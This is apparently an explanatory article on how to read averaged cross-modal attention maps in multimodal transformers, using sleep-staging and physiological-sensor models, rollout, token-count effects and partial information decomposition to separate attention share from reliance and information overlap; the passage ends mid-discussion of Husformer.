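# Reading cross-modal attention maps as evidence of information overlap between sensors

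## What is a cross-modal attention map, and what does it mean for sensors to overlap?

A cross-modal attention map is a table of weights from a neural network that processes several kinds of sensor signal together. Each weight, between 0 and 1, is the share of attention that one piece of a signal receives when the network updates its representation of another piece, often from a different sensor. Researchers average these weights over many recordings, colour the table as a heat map, and infer from it which sensors the model relies on and which carry the same information. Both inferences go beyond the weights themselves, and judging them takes some knowledge of how the network computes the weights and what "the same information" can mean.

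Sleep staging is a typical use. Technologists divide a night's recording into 30-second windows and label each one as wakefulness, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep or one of three other stages. In *Promoting cross-modal representations to improve multimodal foundation models for physiological signals*, Fang, Sandino and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this from four modalities, or kinds of sensor signal: brain activity (EEG), eye movement (EOG), muscle activity (EMG) and the heartbeat (ECG). The recordings came from 1,985 people. The attention heat map for the model trained directly on the stage labels showed strong vertical bands. In almost every row, the weight was concentrated in the same few columns, most of which belonged to EEG and EOG.

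They also trained models on one sensor at a time. EEG alone reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the five stages) of 0.717, EOG 0.697, EMG 0.461 and ECG 0.279, where guessing gives 0.2. So the brightest columns belong to the two sensors that are most informative on their own. All four sensors together reached only 0.737, so much of what EOG reveals about the sleep stage is probably in the EEG already. The attention weights don't directly measure how much the model relies on EEG and EOG or how much the two sensors overlap, though a reader could take the map as evidence of either.

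### How attention produces the weights

The model cuts each 30-second signal into one-second pieces and turns each piece into a vector of 512 numbers, called a token. Four signals give 120 tokens. The model then adds two vectors to each token, one marking its position in time and the other its modality, and places all 120 tokens in a single sequence.

Attention lets each token take in content from the others. The network multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns the scores for one query into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. The token's output is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. With the queries,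 keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a query or key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors.

In a made-up row that illustrates the arithmetic, the query comes from one EEG token, d is 64, and there are only four tokens to attend to, one from each sensor.

| | EEG | EOG | EMG | ECG |
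|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of query and key | 16 | 12 | 0 | −4 |
| Divided by √64 = 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Weight after softmax | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The output for this token is 0.55 times the EEG value vector, plus 0.33 times the EOG value vector, and so on. If we delete the EOG token, the other three scores stay the same, but their weights become 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. The weight on EEG rises by half although the EEG hasn't changed, because an attention weight is always relative to the other scores in its row.

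A real model repeats this operation many times. Fang and colleagues' network has eight layers, and each layer runs eight copies of the operation in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. For one 30-second window, that makes 64 tables of 120 by 120 weights, or 921,600 numbers. Drawing a single map requires combining them, by averaging or some other method. From the second layer on, a column labelled "EEG" also no longer represents EEG alone, because its token already contains material from the other sensors.

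The tables also leave out the residual connection. Each layer adds the output of attention to the token's old vector, so a token keeps its earlier content even if it gives itself no attention. To allow for this, Fang and colleagues follow a common convention and replace each layer's table W with 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, before multiplying the layers together. In the made-up row, the EEG token's weight on itself would rise from 0.55 to about 0.78, and its weight on EOG would fall from 0.33 to about 0.17. The factor of one half is an assumption, because the true proportion depends on the lengths of the two added vectors, which vary from token to token. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a systematic review of explanation methods for multimodal attention models, observe that residual connections carry a significant share of the information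 flow and that researchers have not examined them thoroughly.

### Joint self-attention and cross-attention

Designers combine sensors through attention in two main ways, and the same attention weight means different things in each. *Compound Tokens* (2022) defines attention as self-attention when the queries belong to the same set of vectors they attend to, and as cross-attention otherwise.

In joint self-attention, as in the main part of the sleep model, the tokens of all modalities form one sequence, and each token's attention weights are divided among all of them. The survey *Multimodal Learning with Transformers* (2022) calls this early concatenation. It lets every token draw on the full context, but the computation grows with the square of the combined number of tokens. In cross-attention, the queries come from one modality and the keys and values from another. For EEG queries and EOG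 keys, the formula becomes softmax(Q_EEG K_EOGᵀ / √d) V_EOG. This takes less computation, but according to the survey, no single step covers all the modalities. Fang and colleagues used a hybrid during pretraining, attaching decoders whose queries came from one modality and whose keys and values came from all four.

How to read a map depends on which weights have to add up to 1. Under joint self-attention, each row's weights are divided among the sensors, so EOG's share can be anything from nearly nothing to nearly everything. Under pure cross-attention from EEG to EOG, the whole row goes to EOG by construction, even if the electrodes have come loose. Such a map can show which moments of the EOG signal receive weight, but not whether EOG as a whole matters more than another sensor, because the row includes no other sensor. Kibria and colleagues describe cross-attention layers as difficult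 to interpret even among specialists' tools.

### Share, reliance, quality and overlap

Attention share is the fraction of total attention that goes to one modality's tokens. In the made-up row, EOG's share is 0.33. It is the only quantity discussed here that can be read directly off a map.

Many authors treat an attention weight as more than a share in a weighted average. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) calls each weight "a direct indication" of how important a feature vector is relative to the others, which is fair if "important" means its coefficient in one weighted average. *Toward Interpretable Sleep Stage Classification Using Cross-Modal Transformers* (2022) concludes from attention graphs that EOG had more impact on the prediction in REM sleep and wakefulness, and explains this by the eye movements that occur in those stages.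 *AnySleep* (2025) describes a sleep staging system that accepts varying sets of electrodes and has modules that put as much as 88% of their weight on a single channel (one recorded stream) on average. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model can identify particularly informative modalities or brain regions. The physiology behind the EOG interpretation is sound, and both sleep papers may be right, but they infer impact or informativeness from a share of attention weight, which is a different quantity.

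In *BioSync*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026) write that attention allocation, predictive contribution and sensor reliability "must be kept apart". Their small model uses heart, brain, activity and speech features to score people's risk of cognitive decline. They define predictive contribution as the drop in the complete model's AUC when they remove a modality at test time. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) Predictive contribution is a form of reliance, which is how much a model's output or accuracy changes when a sensor's information is taken away. Reliance covers the sensor's effect through every route in the network, including the residual connections and, in this model, a separate linear path that bypasses attention.

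Sensor reliability, or signal quality, is how clean a recording is, regardless of how the model uses it. Nothing in the softmax formula makes attention scores depend on noise, but there is a reason to hope that attention would follow reliability. If several sensors measure one hidden quantity with independent noise, the best linear combination weights each sensor in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance. With variances of 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Softmax weights are also positive and add up to 1, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues use this resemblance to motivate their design. They also warn against confusing learned attention with calibrated statistical precision.

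A sensor's usefulness depends on the task as well as its signal quality. Even a clean ECG reveals little about sleep stage. But when Fang and colleagues used the same recordings to predict whether a person was under 55, ECG did best of their four pretrained single-sensor models, scoring 0.703 compared with 0.662 for EEG.

Information overlap, the last of the four, is information that two sensors both carry, either about each other or about the quantity to be predicted. It depends only on the signals and the target, not on any model, which makes it hard to read off an attention map. Fang and colleagues pretrained two more models with the same architecture to reconstruct hidden pieces of the signals. In their maps, the bands largely gave way to a more even spread, with most weight on tokens from around the same moment. Training the network differently cannot have changed the overlap between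 a sleeper's brain and eye signals. Some kinds of training may still produce maps that track overlap better than others do. Reconstruction is a plausible candidate because it rewards a model for finding whatever one sensor reveals about another.

### Measuring overlap in bits

The standard measure of what two sensors carry about each other is mutual information. For sensors X1 and X2 it is

I(X1;X2) = Σ p(x1,x2) log₂ [ p(x1,x2) / (p(x1) p(x2)) ],

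with the sum running over all pairs of readings. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. If each sensor gives a fair bit (0 or 1 with equal probability) and the two always agree, it is 1 bit. If they agree nine times in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. Estimating it from long, noisy recordings takes special methods, but for binary examples the formula can be worked by hand.

Overlap of this kind may be useless for the task. Mains hum that leaks into two electrodes raises their mutual information and reveals nothing about sleep. What a designer usually wants to know is how much two sensors share about a target Y, and for that Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition. It splits what the sensors jointly reveal about the target into four parts:

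I(Y;X1,X2) = redundancy + unique 1 + unique 2 + synergy.

Redundancy is the information about Y that either sensor provides alone, unique information is what only one of them provides, and synergy is what only the two together provide. The redundant and unique parts must also add up to the information each sensor provides alone, so I(Y;X1) = redundancy + unique 1, and I(Y;X2) = redundancy + unique 2.

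Suppose first that the target Y is a fair bit and both sensors copy it. Each sensor alone provides 1 bit of information about Y, and so do both together. If no part can be negative, the equations have only one solution, in which redundancy is 1 bit and every other part is zero. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses this as its standard example of redundant information. Here I(X1;X2) is also 1 bit. A model could predict Y from either sensor alone, but a particular model might have learned to use only one and fail when that one drops out, so even complete overlap does not show which sensors a model relies on.

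Now let the sensors be independent fair bits and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Someone who knows only X1 still has a 50% chance of guessing Y, so I(Y;X1) is 0, and so is I(Y;X2). Someone who knows both knows Y, so the single bit of information about Y is all synergy. Both sensors are needed to predict Y, even though I(X1;X2) is 0. Something similar could happen in the body. In an example from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues, a heart-rate pattern may mean only physical exertion when seen alone, but it points to neural decline when brain-signal complexity has collapsed and sleep is fragmented. One of their synthetic datasets includes this kind of interaction by making the class depend on the sign of the product of a heart variable and a brain variable, which is exclusive-or for continuous signals.

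### Why the split depends on the measure

These two examples are unusually easy. In general there are three equations for four unknown parts, and subtracting the last two equations from the first leaves only synergy minus redundancy. A result of zero could mean that the sensors have neither, or that they have large, equal amounts of both. Solving for all four parts requires a definition of redundancy.

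Williams and Beer proposed a measure of redundancy called I_min. For each possible outcome of the target, it takes the amount by which each sensor reduces the surprise of that outcome, keeps the smaller amount, and then averages over outcomes. Consider a target that is a copy of two independent bits, Y = (X1, X2). Each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, or 2 bits of surprise, and knowing either X1 or X2 reduces that to 1 bit. The smaller reduction is therefore always 1 bit, so I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy. The equations then imply 1 bit of synergy and no unique information.

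That result is odd because the two sensors are unrelated and each reports its own half of the target. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, attribute it to confusing the same amount of information with the same information. X1 and X2 each give one bit, but X1's is about the first component and X2's is about the second. They propose an identity property, which requires the redundancy about a copied pair to equal the mutual information between its members, which is zero here. Their own measure satisfies this property.

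| Target Y | I(X1;X2) | Redundancy | Unique, each sensor | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bit that both sensors copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of two independent bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of two independent bits, by I_min | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of two independent bits, by the identity property | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The identity property is still disputed. *On extractable shared information* (2017) cites an example from game theory in which even independent variables can share some information about a target, though it reports that a full bit is considered too much. A more serious problem arises with three sensors that read two independent bits and their exclusive-or, when the target is all three readings together. Each sensor provides 1 bit about the target, but the target holds only 2 bits because any two readings determine the third. The sensors therefore cannot each provide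 a separate bit, so some redundancy must be positive. Yet every pair of sensors is independent and equivalent to the whole target, so the identity property requires zero redundancy for each pair. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to prove that for three or more sources, no decomposition can satisfy even a weak form of the property while keeping every part non-negative and unaffected by relabelling the outcomes.

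Their main theorem requires only two sources and does not assume the identity property. It concerns the chain rule, which says that information about a two-part target equals the information about the first part plus whatever the second part adds once the first is known. Suppose the sensors X1 and X2 are independent bits, and the target consists of X1 and the exclusive-or of X1 and X2. If we count X1 first, the sensors share nothing about it, because X2 is independent of X1. Once X1 is known, the first sensor has no more information to add, so the total redundancy is 0. If we count the exclusive-or first, the sensors again share nothing about it, but once it is known each sensor determines X1, so they share 1 bit. The order of the parts should not change the total, but here it does. A decomposition therefore has to give up at least one of the chain rule, non-negativity and indifference to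 relabelling.

Authors have not agreed on which properties are essential, and different authors give up different ones. Some measures allow negative parts, and one discussed by Matthias and colleagues assigns −0.585 bits of redundancy to the plain exclusive-or example. *BioSync* states that the information from two modalities has a "unique partition" into four non-negative parts, but this is true only once a measure has been chosen. A figure for the redundancy between two sensors therefore means little without the name of the measure. The choice matters more when there are more sensors. With the four signals of the sleep laboratory, the decomposition has 166 parts, and ordinary mutual information supplies only 15 equations to determine them.

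## How is an averaged attention matrix computed?

An attention map depends on how researchers average the weights, much as a figure for redundancy depends on the chosen measure. The sleep model of Fang and colleagues computes 921,600 weights for every 30-second window, whereas a table with one row and one column per sensor has 16 entries. There are several ways to average the weights into such a table, and they can produce quite different maps.

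### From token weights to a table of sensors

Suppose a model uses joint self-attention. Write w(q, k) for the weight that query token q gives to key token k, in one head of one layer and for one recording. A typical recipe then has four steps:

1. Average w(q, k) over all heads and layers, which gives w̄(q, k).
2. For each query, add up w̄(q, k) over all the tokens of sensor b.
3. Average the result over all the queries that come from sensor a.
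4. Average over all recordings.

For a single recording, the first three steps amount to

S(a, b) = (1/|T_a|) Σ_{q in T_a} Σ_{k in T_b} w̄(q, k),

where T_a is the set of tokens from sensor a and |T_a| is their number. Each row of S adds up to 1. S(EEG, ECG) is the share of attention that EEG tokens give to ECG tokens, and it usually differs from S(ECG, EEG). Mutual information between two signals, by contrast, is the same in both directions, so an averaged attention matrix can't be a table of mutual information without some further step.

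Often researchers want a single number for each sensor. The attention share of sensor b is

share(b) = Σ_q Σ_{k in T_b} w̄(q, k) / Σ_q Σ_k w̄(q, k),

where q now runs over all queries and the k in the denominator over all tokens. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, use this formula to pick which of a robot's inputs to switch off during training.

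Every query counts equally in the share, so a sensor with more tokens has more influence on the result. Suppose a model has 30 heart tokens and 5 skin-conductance tokens. The heart queries give 0.9 of their attention to heart tokens, and the skin queries give 0.5 of theirs. Averaged over all 35 queries, the heart's share is 0.84. Averaging the two rows of the sensor table instead gives 0.70. Both averages are valid, but a reader who sees only a heart share of 0.84 can't tell which one was used.

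The choice of which queries to include also matters. In Fang and colleagues' network, the classifier takes the average of all the output tokens, so every row affects the prediction. Many other networks add a summary token that belongs to no sensor, and the classifier receives only that token. In the last layer, averaging in the other tokens' rows then adds weights that have no effect on the prediction. *Token-Level Cross-Modal Transformer with Contrastive Multi-Task Learning for Breast Cancer Subtype Classification* (2026) therefore treats the summary token's row separately. It describes the row as capturing how much the fused representation "relies on" each modality, although the row only measures each modality's share of the attention weight.

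Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues also take only the summary token's row. They average it over heads, drop the token's weight on itself, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The rescaling makes people easier to compare but hides how much weight the token had on itself. A summary token with a weight of 0.8 on itself and 0.1 on each of two sensors ends up with the same rescaled weights, 0.5 per sensor, as one with 0.1 on itself and 0.45 on each sensor.

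### Sensors with unequal numbers of tokens

If every query spreads its attention evenly over 30 heart tokens and 5 skin tokens, each token gets 1/35, or about 0.029. Together, the heart tokens get 0.857 of the attention and the skin tokens get 0.143. The heart column on a heat map would be six times as bright, purely because the designer divided the heart signal into six times as many tokens.

The sleep model avoids this problem. Fang and colleagues used a single EEG channel and gave each of their four sensors 30 tokens, so uniform attention would give each a share of 0.25. Other recordings are harder to balance. *Husformer* (2022), which describes a model for recognizing emotion and mental workload, uses one dataset with 32 EEG channels and one skin-conductance channel. One token per channel per second would give EEG 32 times as many tokens as skin conductance. Another of its datasets has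 chest sensors sampled 700 times a second and a wrist skin sensor sampled 4 times a second. If each token covered a fixed number of samples, each chest sensor would have 175 times as many tokens as the wrist sensor.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoMM*, a benchmark for models that judge emotion from text, audio and video, correct for this with a normalized mean attention score. For a query q and a modality m with the set of tokens K_m, it is

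nMAS(m) = (1/|K_m|) Σ_{k in K_m} w(q, k),

which is the average weight per token instead of the total. They compute it for one query, the position from which the model produces its answer, and keep each head and layer separate. In the uniform example, both sensors score 0.029.

The next table adds a second case, in which the model does favour the skin sensor.

| | Heart, 30 tokens | Skin, 5 tokens |
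|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention: share | 0.857 | 0.143 |
| Uniform attention: mean per token | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Skin favoured: share | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Skin favoured: mean per token | 0.020 | 0.080 |

In the second case, a map of shares still shows the heart as the brighter column, although each skin token gets four times as much weight as each heart token. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) use a related index in *When Language Overrules*, which is a modality's share of attention divided by its share of the tokens. Here the index is 0.7 for the heart and 2.8 for the skin. It is convenient because uniform attention always gives a value of 1.

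The two ways of counting can give very different results. In the last two layers of a video-and-language model that Wu and colleagues examined, the video received 50.9% of the attention, slightly more than the text. Yet the average text token received about 158 times as much attention as the average video token. A researcher could use the same weights to report either that the model attends about evenly to both or that it almost ignores the video.

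The choice between the share and the mean per token depends on the question. Attention outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, so thirty nearly identical heart tokens with a weight of 0.029 each contribute about as much as one such token with a weight of 0.857. The share therefore measures how much weight each sensor has in that sum. The mean per token measures whether the model attends to a sensor's tokens more than chance would predict, and it can be low even when that sensor's total contribution is large.

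Taking the mean per token also does not remove every effect of token counts. Wu and colleagues kept the text fixed and repeated the other modality's tokens 5 or 10 times, which adds no information. In the last layers of a model that answers questions about time series, the ratio of the average text token's weight to the average series token's weight rose from 3.5 to 9.3 and then 16.3. In a model for graphs, the ratio rose from 0.20 to 0.69 and then 1.35, so the average text token went from receiving less weight than the average graph token to receiving more.

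Wu and colleagues attribute this to dilution, but dilution within a single softmax wouldn't change the ratio, because extra copies with the same scores enlarge the denominator and shrink every weight by the same factor. The rise has to come from changes in the scores or from the averaging, and averaging alone can produce it. Suppose there is one text token and one sensor token. One head gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so their average weights are equal. With ten copies of the sensor token and no change in any score, the text token's average weight is 0.242 and each copy's is 0.076, which raises the ratio from 1 to 3.2.

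Deleting tokens also changes the map. *OmniScope* (2026) describes a model that takes in sound and video. Its attention initially stays within short time windows, with very little between modalities. After tokens are deleted at random, the parts of the map that connect different modalities become brighter, even though the deletion can't have increased the overlap between sound and picture.

### Which weights have to add up to 1

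Token counts affect shares only when the sensors compete for the same weights, and in pure cross-attention they don't. Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, set out the difference for image generators. Let s_j be the score between an image token and text token j. The image token's weight on that text token is

joint self-attention: exp(s_j) / (Σ_text exp(s) + Σ_image exp(s)),

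cross-attention: exp(s_j) / Σ_text exp(s).

One of the generators they study has 4,096 image tokens and 512 text tokens. If all scores were equal, the text would receive one ninth of each image token's attention in the joint layout and all of it in cross-attention. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), a report on a video generator, likewise describes how text tends to lose influence as the number of video tokens grows in layers where text and video share a softmax.

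Adding a constant to all the scores in a row also leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Suppose a heart query has scores of 2 and 1 with two skin tokens. In cross-attention, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. They would be the same if the scores were −10 and −11 because neither skin token matched the query. If a heart token with a score of 0 is added to the same softmax, as in the joint layout, the skin tokens together get 0.91 of the attention in the first case and less than 0.0001 in the second. Only the joint layout can therefore show when most of the attention goes to heart tokens instead of skin tokens.

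Each query's weights sum to 1 in pure cross-attention, which fixes the values in a heat map with one cell per pair of sensors. Summing the weights from each query makes every cell 1. Averaging over all pairs of tokens instead makes every cell 1 divided by the number of key tokens. With 30 heart and 5 skin tokens, the heart-to-skin cell is 0.2 and the skin-to-heart cell is 0.033, for any recording and any trained or untrained network. The sixfold difference comes only from the token counts, though it could look as if the heart stream draws six times as strongly on the skin stream as the reverse.

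*Semantic Context-aware mOdality fUsion Transformer (SCOUT)* (2026) shows one way to avoid this. The system writes pathology reports from microscope slides and has separate cross-attention for three streams of visual information. The paper uses the attention weights only to show which parts of the slide each stream attends to. It measures how much each stream contributes using the values of a separate gate that mixes the streams.

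Some designs lie between the two layouts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Phone-Induced Pedestrian Distraction via a Multimodal Fusion Transformer*, combine images of pedestrians with the positions of their joints. Each query comes from one modality, as in cross-attention, but the keys come from both. There is one token per modality for each video frame, so raising one modality's weight lowers the other's, and uniform attention gives each 0.5. Readers need to check the formula to see this, because the name "cross-modal attention" doesn't make it clear.

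Even in the joint layout, a reader should know whether a map shows whole rows or only the part between modalities. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) divides the joint matrix into text-to-text, text-to-image, image-to-text and image-to-image blocks. It notes that generally only part of the image tokens' attention falls in the image-to-text block, and the rest falls in the image-to-image block. The share within a modality can be large. *TransFusionOdom* (2023), which estimates a vehicle's motion from laser and inertial sensors, reports that about 0.75 of the attention stays within the query's own modality. Rescaling the cross-modal block to add up to 1 would hide this.

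### What the averages cancel

Suppose the heart sensor gets 0.9 of the attention and the skin sensor 0.1 in half of the recordings, and the shares are reversed in the other half. Each sensor averages 0.5. A model that gives both sensors 0.5 every time produces the same averaged matrix, so the average hides whether a model switches between sensors. If the switching follows something meaningful, such as which sensor is working or which sleep stage the person is in, averaging discards that information.

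Reporting the standard deviation across recordings along with the average distinguishes these cases, since it is 0.4 in the first model and 0 in the second. In one of the simulated groups of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues, it is about 0.02, so the average describes nearly every subject well. When they tried training settings that raised it to about 0.09, the model's AUC on held-out subjects fell from 0.874 to 0.769. Weights that vary from person to person therefore don't by themselves show that the model is adapting usefully.

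Attention can differ as much between layers as between recordings. In one image-and-language model, Wu and colleagues found that the average text token received 2.3 times as much attention as the average image token in the first two layers, 21 times in the middle two and 33 times in the last two. In a larger model of the same family, the ratios were 9, 92 and 24, so a map of the last layers alone would miss the peak in the middle layers.

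Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, build on a similar pattern, in which early layers attend more to the image and later layers more to the text. They compute the visual share separately for each head and label some early heads as mainly perceptual and some late heads as mainly involved in reasoning. Averaging over heads and layers would hide the difference between these groups in a single intermediate value.

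### Attention rollout

A plain average over layers has another flaw. It treats a weight in the eighth layer as if it pointed to the raw signal, although the tokens there are already mixtures. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. It is the method behind Fang and colleagues' sleep maps, including the adjustment A = 0.5W + 0.5I for the residual connection. W is a layer's table of weights averaged over heads, and rollout multiplies the adjusted tables together with the last layer on the left:

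R = A_L … A_2 A_1.

Each entry of R sums the strengths of all routes from one input token to one output token, where a route's strength is the product of the weights along it.

Take two layers and two tokens, one from the heart and one from the skin, in that order. The weights are

W1 = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]] and W2 = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.3, 0.7]].

Mixing in the identity matrix gives

A1 = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]] and A2 = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.15, 0.85]].

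Skin input can reach the heart's output token by two routes. It can enter the heart token in the first layer and stay there in the second, which contributes 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. Or it can stay in the skin token during the first layer and move across in the second, which contributes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The total is 0.275.

| | Heart output: from heart | Heart output: from skin | Skin output: from heart | Skin output: from skin |
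|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of W1 and W2 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| Product W2W1, no residual connection | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| Rollout A2A1 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.305 | 0.695 |

The plain average is symmetric, while rollout shows slightly more flow from heart to skin than from skin to heart. Leaving out the residual connection makes the skin's output appear to come mostly from the heart. Rollout also depends on the order of the layers. Swapping the two layers would lower its first entry from 0.725 to 0.69 but would not change the plain average.

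Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes in the last of six layers averaged 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. Raw weights from the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69, which suggests that much of the problem comes from treating attention in late layers as attention to the input words. For a second model, which classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared attention with a gradient-based measure of importance, and the last-layer correlations were only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. The improvement on the first task is large, but it may not carry over to other networks, especially those that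 process sensor signals.

They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the most that could flow from each input to each output. In the last layer of the verb model it did about as well as rollout, with a correlation of 0.70, but it takes far more computation. In models where a token can attend only to earlier ones, both methods favour tokens near the start, so they would favour whichever sensor the designer placed first.

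Rollout tracks only the attention weights. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that it omits the value vectors, the normalization and the other processing inside each layer. It therefore can't detect when a token with a large weight has a tiny value vector. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also does not account for the class that the model predicts. A rollout map of a sleeper's signals would therefore not separate evidence for REM sleep from evidence against it.

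Biccari and colleagues' main result concerns the vertical bands that such maps often contain. They use the Dobrushin coefficient to measure how much the rows of a table differ. It is half the largest total difference between any two rows, and it ranges from 0 if all rows are identical to 1 if some pair of rows has no overlap. In the example above it is 0.7 for A1, 0.6 for A2 and 0.42 for their product. The coefficient of a product is never larger than the product of the coefficients, so eight layers with a coefficient of 0.65 each would bring it down to at most about 0.03. The rows would then be nearly identical, and a heat map of them would show vertical bands.

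The multiplication should therefore produce some banding, and Biccari and colleagues warn that identical rows alone are not evidence that the network has learned anything. Fang and colleagues interpret the bands in their sleep-staging map as a sign that the model attends to the same tokens regardless of context. The multiplication may explain part of that banding, but not all of it, because their two pretrained networks have the same eight layers and show much weaker bands. The weights do affect which columns are bright. Biccari and colleagues found that trained and untrained versions of a model that predicts age from blood chemistry had different bright columns.

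### Counting the most-attended tokens

Some researchers count tokens instead of averaging. *Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a driving model that combines a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. For each token from one sensor, the paper finds the five tokens that receive the most weight and counts how many belong to the other sensor. It reports how often all five do and how often at least one does. *TransFuser* (2022), which covers a later version of the model, uses the "at least one" threshold, and *TransFusionOdom* requires at least three.

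The results mean little unless they are compared with chance. If the five tokens were drawn at random, the percentages would be as follows for the 2021 model, which has 64 image and 64 LiDAR tokens, and the 2022 model, which has 110 image and 64 LiDAR tokens.

| Top five tokens from the other sensor | 64 and 64 tokens, either sensor | 110 and 64 tokens, image queries | 110 and 64 tokens, LiDAR queries |
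|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 97.1% | 90.2% | 99.4% |
| At least three | 50.0% | 26.1% | 73.9% |
| All five | 2.9% | 0.6% | 9.8% |

Under the loosest rule, almost every token would appear to draw on the other sensor even if the model had no preference. For image tokens, the 2021 paper reports 88.87% under that rule, which is below chance, and 62.75% for all five, which is far above chance.

Neighbouring patches of an image or a laser scan resemble each other, so their keys do too, and when one scores highly the others are likely to as well. The top five therefore tend to come from the same sensor, which raises the count for "all five" and lowers it for "at least one" even if the model prefers neither sensor. This makes a random draw a rough baseline. An untrained copy of the network would be a better one because it keeps the resemblance between neighbours. Counting also ignores the size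 of the weights, so a token that barely enters the top five counts as much as one that takes nearly all the attention.

### What a published map should state

The papers discussed so far differ in nearly every step.

| Source | Queries | Layers | How it combines the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | All tokens | All eight | Rollout |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues | Summary token | The only one | Mean over heads, own weight dropped, rescaled |
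| Shikada and colleagues | All queries | All | Mean over heads and layers, sum per modality |
| Wu and colleagues | Output tokens | First, middle and last two, separately | Mean over heads, then share or mean per token |
| Sun and colleagues | One answer position | Each separately | Mean per token in each head |
| *SCOUT* | Words of the report | Last | Mean over heads, separate map for each stream |

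Readers can't judge an averaged attention map, or compare two of them, unless the caption or methods section explains how each was computed. At a minimum, the explanation should state which tokens supply the queries, which keys share a softmax, and how many tokens each sensor has. The last two determine the value expected under uniform attention, which can easily be printed beside the map. The explanation should also state which layers and heads were used, any rescaling, and the factor for the residual connection if the map uses rollout. If the map is averaged over recordings, the paper should report how many there were and how much the attention varied between them, preferably with separate maps for conditions in which the model might behave differently. A map from an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture.

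Fang and colleagues state that they capped their colour scale at 0.03 to make their three maps comparable. With 120 tokens, uniform attention gives each one 0.0083, so the scale spans only 3.6 times the uniform value. A token that received 0.3 would have the same colour as one that received 0.03.

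## What have researchers concluded from these maps?

Much of the practice goes back to *Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences* (2019), in which Tsai, Bai and colleagues combined words, facial features and tone of voice to judge sentiment and emotion in videos of people talking. The three streams run at different rates, so the tenth word doesn't line up with the tenth video frame. Earlier systems averaged the video and audio over the duration of each word before training. Tsai and colleagues replaced that step with six cross-attention modules, one for each ordered pair of streams, so a word could draw on any moment of the clip.

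"Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences" illustrates its result with the word "spectacle" from a film review, showing which moments of video and audio the word attends to. The paper concludes that the model captures "long-range crossmodal contingencies" that word alignment would miss, and that its attention picks up correlated signals. Word alignment corresponds to a matrix with weight only along a diagonal, so weight elsewhere shows that the model combines moments that are not simultaneous. These maps are also easier to read than most because the keys and values in every layer come from the other stream's early features, so a column labelled "video" still contains only video. But each row has to add up to 1, so the map can't show whether the video matters at all.

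The other support is the model's accuracy on one set of unaligned clips, where it correctly classified sentiment as positive or negative 81.1% of the time, against 77.6% for the best competitor. This is evidence for the design as a whole, but it doesn't test whether the moments with the most attention weight affected any prediction.

### From conversation to body sensors

*Husformer* applied the same reading to physiological signals. Its maps come from a dataset in which 21 people monitored closed-circuit television while sensors recorded their brain activity (EEG), pulse, skin conductance and eye opening. The model classifies their mental workload as low, medium or high. Each one-second input has 33 tokens: one for pulse, one for skin conductance, five for EEG, 25 for EEG band power (the strength of the brain signal in five frequency bands at five electrodes) and one for the eyes. Queries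 come from one modality and keys from all 33 tokens, so more weight on one sensor does mean less for the others.

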